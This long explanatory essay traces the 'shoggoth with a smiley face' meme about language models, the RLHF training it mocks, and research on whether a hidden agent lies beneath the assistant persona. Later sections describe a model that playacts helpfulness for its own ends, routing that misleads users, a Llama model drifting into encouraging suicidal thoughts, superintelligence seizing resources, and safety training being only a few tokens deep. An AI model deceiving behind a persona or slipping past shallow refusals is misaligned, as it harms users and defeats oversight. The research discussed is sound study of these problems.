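# Tetraspace and the "shoggoth with a smiley face" picture of language models

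## The December 2022 drawing and what its author meant

The "shoggoth with a smiley face" depicts a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, as a monster from horror fiction. The original is a rough black-and-white drawing of two tentacled, many-eyed creatures side by side. The left one is labelled "GPT-3", a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. The right one is labelled "GPT-3 + RLHF". RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. The creatures are nearly mirror images, but the right one has a small smiley-face mask on a tentacle.

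The pseudonymous poster @TetraspaceWest put the drawing on Twitter (now X) at the end of December 2022. The same person writes as Tetraspace Grouping on LessWrong, a forum with a long history of argument about the risks of AI, where their profile begins "Drew the shoggoth and named notkilleveryoneism." "Notkilleveryoneism" is a blunt word for work to prevent AI from causing human extinction. The drawing conveys very little to anyone who does not know both how OpenAI trained its models and what a shoggoth is.

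### From text predictor to assistant

GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, in text from the internet. This stage is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is a base model. A base model picks up a great deal of knowledge, but the task doesn't reward it for answering questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Llama 3.1, a large model from Meta, continues with George W. Bush, then the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, a deadline under a gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3, a model of the same size that was also trained as an assistant, gives Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

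In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI traced the trouble to the language-modelling objective. They called it "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. To address this, they turned GPT-3 into a model named InstructGPT in three steps.

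OpenAI began with supervised fine-tuning. It hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to prompts, and then trained GPT-3 further on these demonstrations, which covered about 13,000 prompts. The model was still predicting the next token, but the text now consisted of examples of the wanted behaviour instead of whatever the web contained. According to Lambert, this stage gives a model its question-and-answer format and a more definite assistant persona, the character in which it replies.

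Next, the contractors ranked several answers to each of some 33,000 prompts from best to worst, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, r. Training adjusts the network so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer a labeller prefers. The predicted probability that a labeller prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. The reward model stands in for a human judge in the last step, which produces more answers than any team of contractors could read and grade.

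That last step is the reinforcement learning itself. The language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty discourages the model from drifting too far from the supervised model. Without a restraint like this, a model tends to produce answers that score well but aren't good, because the reward model only approximates what people like. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the process.

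Fine-tuning had a large effect. Labellers preferred the answers of the largest InstructGPT to those of the same-sized GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they even preferred those of an InstructGPT with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The models had the same architecture, so fine-tuning accounts for the difference between the two of equal size. Ouyang and colleagues noted that they had fitted the model to the stated preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the forty contractors who did the labelling and the researchers themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values. Those preferences shaped the behaviour that the smile in the drawing represents.

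ChatGPT followed in late November 2022, a month before the drawing. OpenAI (2022) introduced it as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and reported using the same methods with small changes in the data. For the supervised stage, for instance, trainers wrote whole conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant. (RLHF has since become one part of a longer sequence, which Lambert calls post-training and which also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The drawing belongs to the period when RLHF drew nearly all the attention.)

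### The monster

The joke also draws on the shoggoths that appear at length in *At the Mountains of Madness*, a novella that H. P. Lovecraft wrote in 1931 and *Astounding Stories* magazine published in 1936. An Antarctic expedition finds a ruined city behind a range of enormous mountains, and the narrator, William Dyer, works out its history from the murals. The builders, whom he calls the Old Ones, came from space to a lifeless Earth and made the shoggoths as servants. Shoggoths were masses of protoplasm with no fixed shape that could grow whatever limb or organ a job needed, and the Old Ones directed them by hypnotic suggestion. In a passage reprinted on the website Cthulhu Eternal, Lovecraft describes them as "slaves of suggestion, builders of cities", and "more and more imitative".

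Over millions of years, some shoggoths developed minds of their own and revolted. The Old Ones put down the revolt but kept the shoggoths, because they depended on shoggoth labour and could no longer create new life. The shoggoths eventually destroyed them. Near the end of the story, Dyer and a student run from a surviving shoggoth, a column of black slime fifteen feet wide and covered in green eyes. It pipes in the language of its dead makers, the only language it has.

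This appealed to people who worked with language models because a base model has no fixed character, imitates whatever text it starts from, and responds to prompts somewhat as a shoggoth responds to suggestion. In *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a study of the meme's history, Goujon and Ricci also point to the plot, in which an overreaching species is ruined by the synthetic servants it made, a fate some AI researchers fear for humanity.

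It is less certain how much of this Tetraspace had in mind in December 2022. Goujon and Ricci trace the outline of the monster's body to a picture of Gl'bgolyb, a colossal tentacled creature in Andrew Hussie's webcomic *Homestuck*, rather than to Lovecraft. They read Tetraspace's use of Microsoft Paint partly as a tribute to Hussie's work and partly as a matter of convenience, since the program is good for quickly producing something crude and recognisable. Neither label in the drawing names the monster. Goujon and Ricci report that its creator described it as an "incomprehensible-eldritch-horror", which fits a shoggoth but also many of Lovecraft's other creatures. Tetraspace has since called it a shoggoth, in the LessWrong profile and to the press, so the name is right, but the servants' revolt is weak evidence of what the drawing meant when it first appeared.

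Tetraspace was not the first to associate neural networks with shoggoths. In 2015 Google's DeepDream, a tool for visualising what an image-recognition network responds to, turned ordinary photographs into slug-like animals covered in eyes, and a Reddit user asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. Goujon and Ricci point out that the monster in that comparison was the output. Tetraspace applied the idea to the model itself, whose output by then was polite and fluent English.

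### The post that the drawing answered

Tetraspace's drawing of the two creatures was a reply to a user called @lovetheusers, who had written that humans "can't accept the truth about GPT-3" and so had modified it "to be understandable". Know Your Meme, an online encyclopaedia of internet jokes, has a screenshot of the post. Read as a reply to that post, the drawing shows the truth about GPT-3 as the left-hand creature and the modification as the mask. The complaint is aimed at people at least as much as at the machine, because the mask is there for an audience that could not bear the sight without it.

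Goujon and Ricci also quote the line "GPT-3 is a mirror" as the truth that humans could not accept. They take it to mean that the model, having absorbed an immense volume of human writing, shows humanity a monstrous reflection of itself. This is an attractive reading of @lovetheusers, but it fits poorly with what Tetraspace later said, because a mirror of humanity is different from a mind unlike any human one.

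The sources differ by a day on when the drawing was posted. *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024), a note to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, and the screenshot both give 6:23 PM on 30 December 2022, while Goujon and Ricci give 31 December. Time zones probably explain the difference, since 6:23 PM in New York is 12:23 AM the next day in Paris. The post was only moderately popular, with 621 likes after a little over two months, far fewer than some of the versions other people made from it.

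Goujon and Ricci also question the accuracy of the labels, because the model that OpenAI had turned into ChatGPT was GPT-3.5, not GPT-3. OpenAI's announcement confirms that they are right about ChatGPT, but this is a weak criticism of the drawing. @lovetheusers had written "GPT-3", and the reply kept the name. The right-hand label also describes InstructGPT exactly, since that model was GPT-3 with RLHF added. People used the names loosely at the time, too. When ChatGPT came out, VentureBeat placed another new OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, in both the "GPT-3 family" and the "GPT-3.5 series" in one sentence.

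### Tetraspace's explanation, and three claims in one picture

In May 2023 Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote an article about the meme and asked its creator, Tetraspace, what it meant. In a message that O'Toole quotes, Tetraspace told him that the monster stands for something whose way of thinking is opaque to people and wholly unlike their own. According to Roose, Tetraspace added that the comparison did not necessarily mean the model was evil or sentient, only that its true nature might be unknowable.

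Many people read more into the picture than this, combining at least three claims. The first is that the model is alien, meaning that whatever happens inside it when it produces text is unlike human thought. The second is that the training is superficial, meaning that supervised fine-tuning and RLHF changed the model's manner and left the rest as it was. The third is that what lies beneath the training is dangerous. None of these claims implies either of the others. A chess program chooses its moves by a process quite unlike a grandmaster's, but it isn't dangerous. A model with only superficial training might be harmless underneath, and thorough training might itself make a model harmful, for instance if the raters reliably preferred flattery to the truth and the model learned to flatter.

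Tetraspace told Roose outright that language models are alien. The claim that human-feedback training is superficial has to be inferred from the drawing, which shows the same body twice, once with a mask that covers almost none of it. The strength of that claim depends on how literally one takes the proportions of a Microsoft Paint sketch. It could mean only that the human-feedback stage is small beside pretraining, which is hard to dispute for the models of 2022. It could also mean that the stage is cosmetic, but the InstructGPT results already pose some difficulty for that reading. On tasks where the answer should use only the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that GPT-3 made things up 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. That difference goes beyond tone, but it is still a difference in behaviour, and someone who believes in the mask can reply that the mask was only supposed to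 change behaviour.

Tetraspace declined to say that GPT-3, the model in the picture, was evil, but has made a darker claim about much more capable systems in comments on LessWrong. Tetraspace argued there that a superintelligence is by definition good at getting what it wants, and that there is no reason to expect what it wants to have anything to do with what humans want. It would take resources that people were using because it had other uses for them. The argument does not depend on malice. When another commenter wondered what such a machine would end up thinking about humans, Tetraspace Grouping suggested, "Oh look, undefended atoms!" O'Toole's gloss on the meme, that AI systems are creatures "indifferent to the desires and needs of humanity", is similar, but he applies it to AI systems in general, while Tetraspace was writing about superintelligence.

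## How the picture spread and was reinterpreted

Within six weeks of Tetraspace's post, Tetraspace and others had added a speech bubble, colour, a human face and a set of labels to the drawing. Each addition changed how viewers were likely to interpret it, and the versions that reached the most people differed from the original.

### The versions of early 2023

The first change to the picture was an added speech bubble. On 14 January 2023 @repligate, the account of a pseudonymous writer called janus, posted the two creatures with the masked one saying that it simply exhibits behaviours "engineered into my programming by my creators". Goujon and Ricci take this as a criticism of OpenAI. ChatGPT was causing repeated controversy at the time, and the creature blames the company for its behaviour.

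An ironic reading fits janus better, because janus's essay *Simulators*, published four months earlier, argued that a base model generates many characters and is none of them. On that view, a chatbot's remark about its own programming is a line that training taught one character to say. The remark is also largely untrue, since nobody engineered most of what a model learns in pretraining. Read this way, the bubble adds a warning against trusting what a model says about itself, which the original picture lacked.

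On 26 January the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander discussed janus's essay in *Janus' Simulators*, on Astral Codex Ten, under headings such as "The Masked Shoggoth On The Right". To mark the post's publication, Tetraspace made a coloured version of the picture, with a bright yellow smile on a greenish body. According to Goujon and Ricci, people later copied this version most widely, on screens and on physical objects.

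Alexander's post interpreted the mask as a character that the model plays. He had previously thought that RLHF made GPT stop simulating and start answering questions. He now thought that GPT could only simulate, and that punishing it for playing bad characters had left it playing a single good one, a helpful, harmless and honest assistant. He then applied the idea to people. In his account, a baby starts as a prediction engine, its parents reward and punish it, and it grows into a character that pleases others and forgets that it was ever anything else. Alexander acknowledged that the shoggoth was meant to show how much GPT differs from humans, but he still found "deep structural similarities" between them. Tetraspace later told *The New York Times* nearly the opposite, that the model thinks in a way wholly unlike human thought.

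Goujon and Ricci found users who likened RLHF to the social masks that very shy or neurodivergent people feel obliged to wear. They also found several "Shoggoth GF" jokes about a girlfriend who is sweet on the outside and alien inside, and they object that these jokes reduce women to manipulative machines.

@anthrupad posted the most influential redrawing on 5 February. It has one large monster instead of two. A pinkish human face sticks out of the monster, and a feeler from the face's mouth curls around a yellow smiley. Arrows label the monster "unsupervised learning" (here, pretraining), the face "supervised fine-tuning" and the smiley "RLHF (cherry on top)". Tetraspace had compared a model before and after training and left out supervised fine-tuning. @anthrupad drew a single finished model with a part for each stage, which made the relative sizes of the parts look like measurements.

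The cherry comes from a 2016 talk by Yann LeCun, then a researcher at Facebook. He compared machine learning to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself, supervised learning as the icing, and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Goujon and Ricci explain that the proportions represent how much information each kind of training supplies. In pretraining on a 500-token passage, the model's prediction is compared with the true text at every token. In RLHF, the reward model gives a 500-token answer a single score, which carries much less information.

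A small cherry can still change a lot, just as one word can tell a bilingual translator which language to write in and so alter everything on the page. For example, people preferred the small InstructGPT to the full-sized GPT-3. LeCun's purpose was also different from @anthrupad's. He was arguing for unsupervised learning, so the bulk of his cake was the valuable part, while the bulk of the drawing is the monster. The proportions have also dated. In December 2024 Lambert wrote, in a piece on OpenAI's reinforcement fine-tuning, that LeCun's cherry "has finally been realized".

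### Out of the group

In February 2023 the word also came to be used for something a user might meet when a chatbot behaved out of character. A pre-release version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot told the *Times* columnist Kevin Roose that it wanted to be "free" and "alive", and a friend in the industry congratulated him on "glimpsing the shoggoth". In *What's With the Shoggoths?*, his slides for a course on training language models, Lambert treats such sightings as a second branch of the lore. His example is the discovery, in the same month, of "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that made models behave bizarrely.

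On 22 February Elon Musk posted a version that drew about 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme. The original had received less than a hundredth as many by early March. Musk's picture, made with the image generator Midjourney, showed a greenish creature partly covered by a chatbot's stock statement that its training makes it "helpful, informative, and objective". It still contrasted polite words with a monstrous speaker, but without a second creature for comparison or any mention of RLHF, it no longer made the point about how the politeness got there.

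In early March, Helen Toner used @anthrupad's figure in a thread that explained the three training stages and, at the end, the cake. Toner worked at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board at the time. The thread had nearly 700,000 views, and Lambert describes its readers as a policy audience. Four days later, someone created an entry on the picture at Know Your Meme. Lambert also notes that the engineer Chip Huyen used the same figure in a widely read technical explainer in May.

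By the time Roose's article about the meme appeared in *The New York Times* on 30 May, people were selling or giving away shoggoth stickers, clothing, mugs, badges and soft toys. His headline described the monster as "an octopus-like creature", a description that later mattered to a historian of empire.

### What a search of X found

To trace all this systematically, Goujon and Ricci searched X for posts that contained "shoggoth" or the misspelling "shogoth", along with at least one of "ai", "ia", "rlhf", "reinforcement", "learning" and "artificial intelligence". The search returned 2,520 posts. After cleaning, 1,271 posts remained, with 630 images, dating from February 2014 to January 2024. They then mapped the images by visual similarity and identified sixteen groups, including successive versions of the meme, soft toys and figurines, combinations with other memes, and attempts at jailbreaking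 (talking a chatbot out of its restrictions).

For most of the decade, few posts linked AI with shoggoths. After the DeepDream comparison of 2015, people made shoggoths on purpose by typing the word into image generators such as DALL·E and Stable Diffusion. The comparison was still based on eyes, tentacles and gloom. Posts multiplied from February 2023, stayed common for about five months and then declined, apart from a brief revival around the *Times* article. Goujon and Ricci connect the rise with the response to Alexander's post. But Bing's outburst, @anthrupad's figure and Musk's post all came in the same month, and a count of posts can't separate their effects.

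The study's main idea is that the picture has two uses, which the English translation calls "letting-know" and "knowing-how". Letting-know means signalling membership of a group. People who posted the first drawing showed that they followed the news about language models, read the right forums and got the joke. Goujon and Ricci compare it to a shibboleth, a password by which members recognise each other. Knowing-how means using the picture to teach how the models work, and their prime example is @anthrupad's labelled figure. The two uses reinforced each other, because the more people posted a cryptic monster, the more outsiders asked what it meant, and answering them was also a way to display expertise. Toner's thread fits this account well. However, the distinction works better for uses than for pictures, since even Tetraspace's original taught a little to anyone who looked up "RLHF".

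A keyword search of one platform misses pictures that people posted without the keyword. In the screenshot on Know Your Meme, Tetraspace's original reply has no text beyond the labels in the drawing, and Musk's caption doesn't name the monster either, so the search alone would probably have missed the two most important posts. It would also miss deleted posts, posts in most other languages, and whatever people said in offices, private chats and conference corridors, where engineers share much of their in-joking. Goujon and Ricci read forums, blogs and the press to fill in the story, but their counts come from X alone. The counts also can't show why people posted. When the researchers say a post was meant to signal membership, that is their interpretation, though often a plausible one.

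### Markets, empires and the Old Ones

The publicity brought in readers with other interests. The most developed reading came from Farrell and Shalizi (2023), a political scientist and a statistician. In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, an article for *The Economist*, they agreed that language models are shoggoths but argued that people have already lived with such monsters for centuries, in the form of the market system, bureaucracy and even electoral democracy.

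The argument is based on how societies handle knowledge. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), a longer version of it, begins with pre-modern communities, in which people mostly traded with and took orders from people they knew. Human minds cope well with this, but nobody can run a complex society through chains of acquaintance. Markets and state bureaucracies gather scattered knowledge impersonally, on a scale no individual can take in, and turn it into simplifications people can use. A language model does something similar with the written record. Farrell therefore grants that the model is vast and incomprehensible, but argues that behind the mask is "what we have said and written, viewed from an alienating external vantage point".

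In his own summary, *On Shoggothim* (2023), on Three-Toed Sloth, Shalizi uses the psychologist Alison Gopnik's phrase "cultural technologies" for the models and describes them as closer to library catalogues than to individual minds. He concedes that they differ from markets and states, which run on human beings, whereas a language model takes in the products of human intelligence.

The analogy is weakest on that difference. In a comment on *A dangerous degree of accidental intelligence*, a post about the article on the linguistics blog Language Log, a reader objected that people who fear AI are thinking of something that could carry on without humanity. A market could not carry on without people. Another reader replied that Farrell and Shalizi had not overlooked this fear but rejected it. The reply is fair to their position, and a later academic version of the argument, *AI as Social Technology*,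 calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a similarity between today's models and markets can't establish what later systems will be able to do without us.

Tetraspace said the drawing meant that the model is alien but not necessarily evil, and Farrell and Shalizi's view is closer to this than it first appears. A market consists entirely of human choices, but the process that produces its results doesn't happen in anyone's head. Something made of human writing can be alien in the same way. The two accounts differ about the future, because Tetraspace expects a superintelligence with its own aims to be lethal.

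In *The Octopus Is Back*, Antoinette Burton (2024), a historian of the British empire, connects the shoggoth's tentacles to the octopus, which she points out has stood for world domination for at least 150 years. Fred W. Rose's popular war maps used the octopus for imperial expansion, and cartoonists of the 1880s drew a "devil-fish" with the head of John Bull, the figure who personified England, and an arm on each of England's possessions, among them India, Egypt, Jamaica and Malta. German and Japanese publications took up the image before the First World War. Burton complains that "Shoggy" has become a goofy mascot that amuses people who ought to be thinking about power. She cites research on radiology in which algorithms referred fewer Black patients for further care than white patients with similar signs of disease, and she calls empires "the original racial bias machines".

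The argument is weak as a history of this drawing. Burton offers no evidence that Tetraspace had imperial cartoons in mind, and Goujon and Ricci trace the outline to a webcomic. The meaning differs too. Readers of the 1880s knew whose arms were around Egypt and what he wanted there, whereas Tetraspace's monster stands for something whose thinking nobody understands. The argument is much stronger as a criticism of what the drawing leaves out. A company built GPT-3, chose the labellers and sold the result, but the picture shows no owner, and among the well-known versions only @repligate's speech bubble mentions the creature's creators.

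Hedonic Escalator's 2026 LessWrong essay *The LLM shoggoth meme is weirder than you think* argues that people who use the image have mostly forgotten the novella it came from. Lovecraft's sympathy shifts during the story to the Old Ones, who made the shoggoths, and the narrator finally exclaims of them that "whatever they had been, they were men!" The essay reads the shoggoths not as people but as mimics that can fill any role and have no self, and it describes their revolt as closer to a malfunction than a rebellion. Long after the revolt, they still clumsily copy the art and voices of the civilisation they destroyed. The essay calls the creation of the shoggoths the greatest injustice done to them.

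Hedonic Escalator aims this at successionists, people who think it acceptable or even good for AI to replace humanity. The essay argues that any successors to humanity should be persons with good and meaningful lives, as the Old Ones were. Nobody knows how to ensure this, so a sincere successionist should want more safety research, not less. One commenter doubted that this aim is compatible with corrigibility, an AI's disposition to accept correction, including being changed or shut down. In the commenter's view, a being that can't resist changes to its values is a capable servant, and therefore a shoggoth. Another commenter thought corrigibility by far the easiest goal to define and test, and worthy successors the hardest, because people who attempt them can talk themselves into seeing any hopeful sign as success. Both objections have force, and they leave the essay with an aim that may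 be admirable but offers little guidance on what to build first.

The malfunction reading is also open to doubt, because Lovecraft gives the shoggoths a "separate and occasionally stubborn volition", which sounds more like a will than a fault. According to the essay, Tetraspace wanted a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible, and the aptness of the plot was luck. An early version of the essay said that the drawing satirised the idea of RLHF as a mask over something alien, but the author corrected this after a commenter pointed out that Tetraspace agreed with the idea.

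### The word in 2026

When LessWrong's editors picked out the essay for wider attention, one of them wrote that the team behind the site says "shoggoth" instead of "LLM" (large language model) in everyday speech, as in "I asked shoggoth". The word saves them from specifying which model they used. It also reminds them that they are working with "alien entities we don't fundamentally understand or trust", whereas saying "I asked Claude" encourages them to imagine a person. This is the later use closest to what Tetraspace told Roose, but using one name for every model hides real differences between them.

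Colin Fraser had proposed a narrower use, which Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quoted. Fraser reserved "the Shoggoth" for the language model and "Claude" for a character in the stories it writes. In Fraser's terms, the Shoggoth writes the reply whenever someone asks Claude a question.

Lambert teaches the meme in his slides as "necessary lore" for people learning to train models. He considers it in many ways "stronger than ever", and shows stickers from a party he held at a machine-learning conference in December 2025. But he thinks it is now less about RLHF than about how little anyone understands these systems, especially as developers scale up reinforcement learning. If he is right, the picture now has less to do with the training method named in its label and is closer to what Tetraspace said it meant.

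At Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the picture has acquired a more exact and more sinister meaning. *The persona selection model*, a 2026 post by Sam Marks and colleagues, sets out a range of views on how much of an AI assistant's behaviour its persona explains. The masked shoggoth, which the post calls "popular", is at one end of this range. In Anthropic's figure, it stands for a language model with its own agency that playacts the assistant only to serve its own inscrutable ends. Tetraspace had claimed only that the model was alien. Responding to the post, Dumas, a LessWrong contributor, recalled a redrawing by @vgel in which the mask also influences the shoggoth.

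The shoggoth has become established in general writing. *The American Scholar*, a long-established magazine, titled an article about writing for AI readers *Baby Shoggoth Is Listening*. In November 2026 Caddy, in *Have we unleashed a cosmic horror with AI?*, told newcomers about a 2022 image of a shoggoth in "a little yellow smiley face mask", which she takes to represent training and safeguards. The 2022 mask was actually black and white, and the yellow one appeared a month later in the version that most people remember.

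*Apocalypse Mascots*, a joke plug-in by Accidental Intelligence for Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, puts a small monster called Yoggy above the user's prompt. Yoggy grows eyes when the agent reads files, hands when it edits them, and further parts as it reaches the web, other applications and copies of itself. Yoggy's size therefore depends on how much access the user has given the agent, a danger unrelated to how the model thinks. While the agent works, Yoggy holds up the 2022 smiley, which stays on the screen if the user hides the monster.

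## Does the picture describe language models correctly?

Two of the three claims that people read into the drawing are about how language models work: that something alien lies beneath the polite manner, and that training as an assistant barely changed it. Evidence since 2022 counts against a single hidden creature with plans of its own, though not decisively. The idea of a thin mask is better supported, but "thin" can mean several things.

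### One creature or many masks

janus's *Simulators*, from September 2022, gave an account of base models with no creature in it. Earlier writing on AI risk had mostly imagined an agent that pursues a goal, an oracle that answers questions truthfully or a genie that carries out commands. In Lambert's summary of the essay, a base model is none of these but a simulator of its training text.

janus compared the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen in an exam, but nobody blames physics for a wrong answer, since the same laws also move the pen of the student who gets it right. Likewise, GPT-3 can write a villain's plan and then the scene in which it fails, and has no stake in either. The linguist Milička (2024), in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, drew a practical rule from this. When someone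 reports that a language model cannot do something, they have only failed to find a character, based on that model, that can.

On this view there is nobody behind the mask. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *LLMs cannot usefully be moral patients* used this point to argue that the masked shoggoth does not follow from janus's ideas, and quoted janus's remark that GPT does not seem to be a roleplayer, "only that it roleplays". The confusion is understandable, because Scott Alexander's post introduced many readers to janus's essay and the shoggoth together.

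In March 2023 a LessWrong user, Robert_AIZI, objected to the meme in a post quoted in Lambert's slides, asking whether there was any evidence of a "real identity" in the model, or whether it might be "just a pile of masks". RogerDearnaley replied that he had always assumed the shoggoth was masks all the way down, which was why it had so many eyes. Gwern, a well-known writer on AI, answered that masks don't compute, so something beneath them has to do the acting.

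Both replies defend the shoggoth by making it less frightening. If it is a pile of masks, it has no aims apart from theirs, and its safety depends on which masks come up. If it is whatever computes the next token, it certainly exists and is unlike a person, but computing the next token doesn't imply wanting anything. Either reply is consistent with what Tetraspace told Roose, that the model thinks in a way humans don't understand, but neither preserves the hidden schemer that many people see in the picture.

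A related objection on LessWrong says that GPT-3 was already a mess of human faces, and that RLHF trimmed them down and glued some together. On this view, the left-hand creature should be covered in faces, and the smile should be made from a few of them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) develops a similar idea. It defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents, and describes the view that later training assembles the assistant from fragments of many such speakers. The assistant would then inherit values from those fragments, including some its developers never intended. Developers could look for the sources of those values in the training text.

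Milička grants that the shoggoth captures the model's many shapes and "a certain inhumanness", but he calls the image dehumanising. He thinks it places the model at the bad end of a scale of human qualities, when the model doesn't belong on that scale at all. He also thinks that the people who use the image are mainly those who feel threatened by AI, and that they use it to demean the characters that models produce. That doesn't fit Tetraspace, who said that the comparison need not imply evil, or Lambert, who hands out the stickers. Milička is more convincing when he insists on separating the model from its characters, but the drawing does separate them, and does so better than the everyday habit of using "ChatGPT" for both.

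### Anthropic's range of views

*The persona selection model* builds on the simulator view. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a model to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They describe a range of views, with the masked shoggoth at one end, that differ on whether anything other than a character pursues goals.

What they call the operating system view is at the opposite end from the shoggoth. In this view, the model only runs the simulation, and any goals belong to the character inside it. Between these they place a "router", a simple mechanism that chooses which character appears. Their example is a model that developers train to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies, or it might normally play Alice but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever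 the Olympics come up. In the second case, the system misleads its user although no character has lied. They also consider a human-like actor who plays the Assistant for reasons of its own, and a story that leads the Assistant towards a bad ending, as in a novel about a good man's corruption.

Which of these views is right matters in practice. The LessWrong post *Are we aligning the model or just its mask?* points out that giving the Assistant good values might be most of the work of alignment if nothing else drives the model's behaviour, but is not enough if something else does.

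*The persona selection model* reports an observation that counts against a strong shoggoth. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated them as part of a data file and produced the rest of the file instead of a poem, much as a base model would. According to the paper, trained assistants usually show no more sign of coherent goals outside conversations than base models do.

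Another experiment complicates the opposite view. Researchers wrote a message in which a user offers Claude two tasks, one it tends to prefer and one it dislikes, and says that a coin flip will decide. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model complete it. In one version, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with the side that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, the base model typically split its probability about evenly between the two sides. A pure predictor of text should do the same, so training had changed more than what the model writes as the Assistant.

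Someone who accepts the shoggoth picture can say that the model itself has acquired preferences, while someone who accepts the operating system picture can say that the Assistant's traits have leaked into other text. Dumas favours something like the second explanation, in which the character steers the simulator that produces it. Even under the first explanation, the shoggoth would have the same preferences as its mask, so it would be unlike the creature people fear.

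Other work suggests that the Assistant has a special status among the characters a model can play. According to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), models trained as assistants can recognise when they are producing their own text, while base models cannot. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports a direction in models' activations, the numbers that a network computes as it processes text, that tracks how Assistant-like the current character is. In a long conversation with a simulated user in distress, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the Assistant along this direction and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Limiting the drift reduced the harm. *The persona selection model* adds that the same direction exists in the corresponding base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional kinds of people.

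Marks and colleagues remain "genuinely uncertain" which view is right. They also warn that features a model keeps from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learns later, so researchers looking inside a model may find familiar human characters partly because their tools detect those more easily.

### What the mathematics of RLHF implies

In January 2023 Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that ChatGPT was "no more advanced than its predecessors" and merely covered up their alien nature more effectively. There is a mathematical argument for something like this. It starts from the penalty that keeps RLHF from moving a model too far from where it began. With that penalty, the quantity to maximise is

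average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and β sets the price of moving. Lambert gives the exact solution. For a prompt x and an answer y with reward r(x, y),

new probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one.

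Suppose a model has only two possible answers to a question, a polite one with a probability of 10% and a rude one with a probability of 90%, and the reward model scores the polite one a point higher. If β is 0.25, training multiplies the polite answer's weight by exp(4), or about 55. The weights are then 5.46 and 0.9, so the polite answer's probability is 5.46/6.36, or about 86%. If β is 1, its probability rises to only 23%. In both cases, training only changes the probabilities of two answers that the model could already give.

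This is weaker support for the picture of a mask on an unchanged body than it seems, because a language model gives almost every string of words some tiny probability, so "what was already there" includes nearly everything anyone could write. An answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward advantage of only about 3.5 points, at the same β, to reach even odds. Smaller advantages can also add up over repeated training. If developers start each round from the model trained in the last one, a one-point advantage multiplies the odds by 55 every round, and four rounds raise the one-in-a-million answer to about 90%.

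The restraint disappears as β approaches zero. With no penalty, the best solution puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer, however unlikely it was at first, and the starting model affects only where the search begins. Long reinforcement learning with a weak penalty can therefore produce behaviour that pretraining made extremely rare. According to Lambert, most RLHF still used the penalty in 2026, but the argument does not apply to training that drops it.

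*The persona selection model* takes this possibility seriously. Reinforcement learning has produced superhuman players of chess and Go from randomly initialised networks, which had no human characters to draw on, so any goal-seeking they learned had to be alien in the shoggoth's sense. The evidence it cites for language models is mixed. In one study, models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers, as one would expect if later training mostly draws out existing abilities. In another, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The authors say that post-training "scaled up substantially" during 2025, and by the end of that year they hadn't found that their persona account predicted behaviour any worse. But they expect larger training runs to leave more room for goals that belong to no character.

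### Where safety training makes its changes

The formula also describes only the ideal result on the training prompts. It doesn't specify how a real network achieves that result, and a network can take shortcuts. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found one in how models refuse harmful requests. They compared base and safety-trained versions of two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They ran both versions of each model through the same harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at every token. The divergence was far larger over the first few tokens than later on. After those first tokens, the safety-trained model predicted the rest of a harmful answer much as its base model did.

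On a test of 330 harmful requests, the trained Llama began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the trained Gemma began 96.7% of its replies with "I am unable". The base Llama gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when the researchers started its reply with "I apologize, but I cannot", the figure fell to 2.1%. The base model had already learned in pretraining how a refusal continues, so safety training mainly had to supply the first words.

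Qi and colleagues have a plausible explanation. The people who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal, so supervised fine-tuning contains no such reversals. During reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never reaches the middle of a harmful answer, so it gets no penalty for what it would write there.

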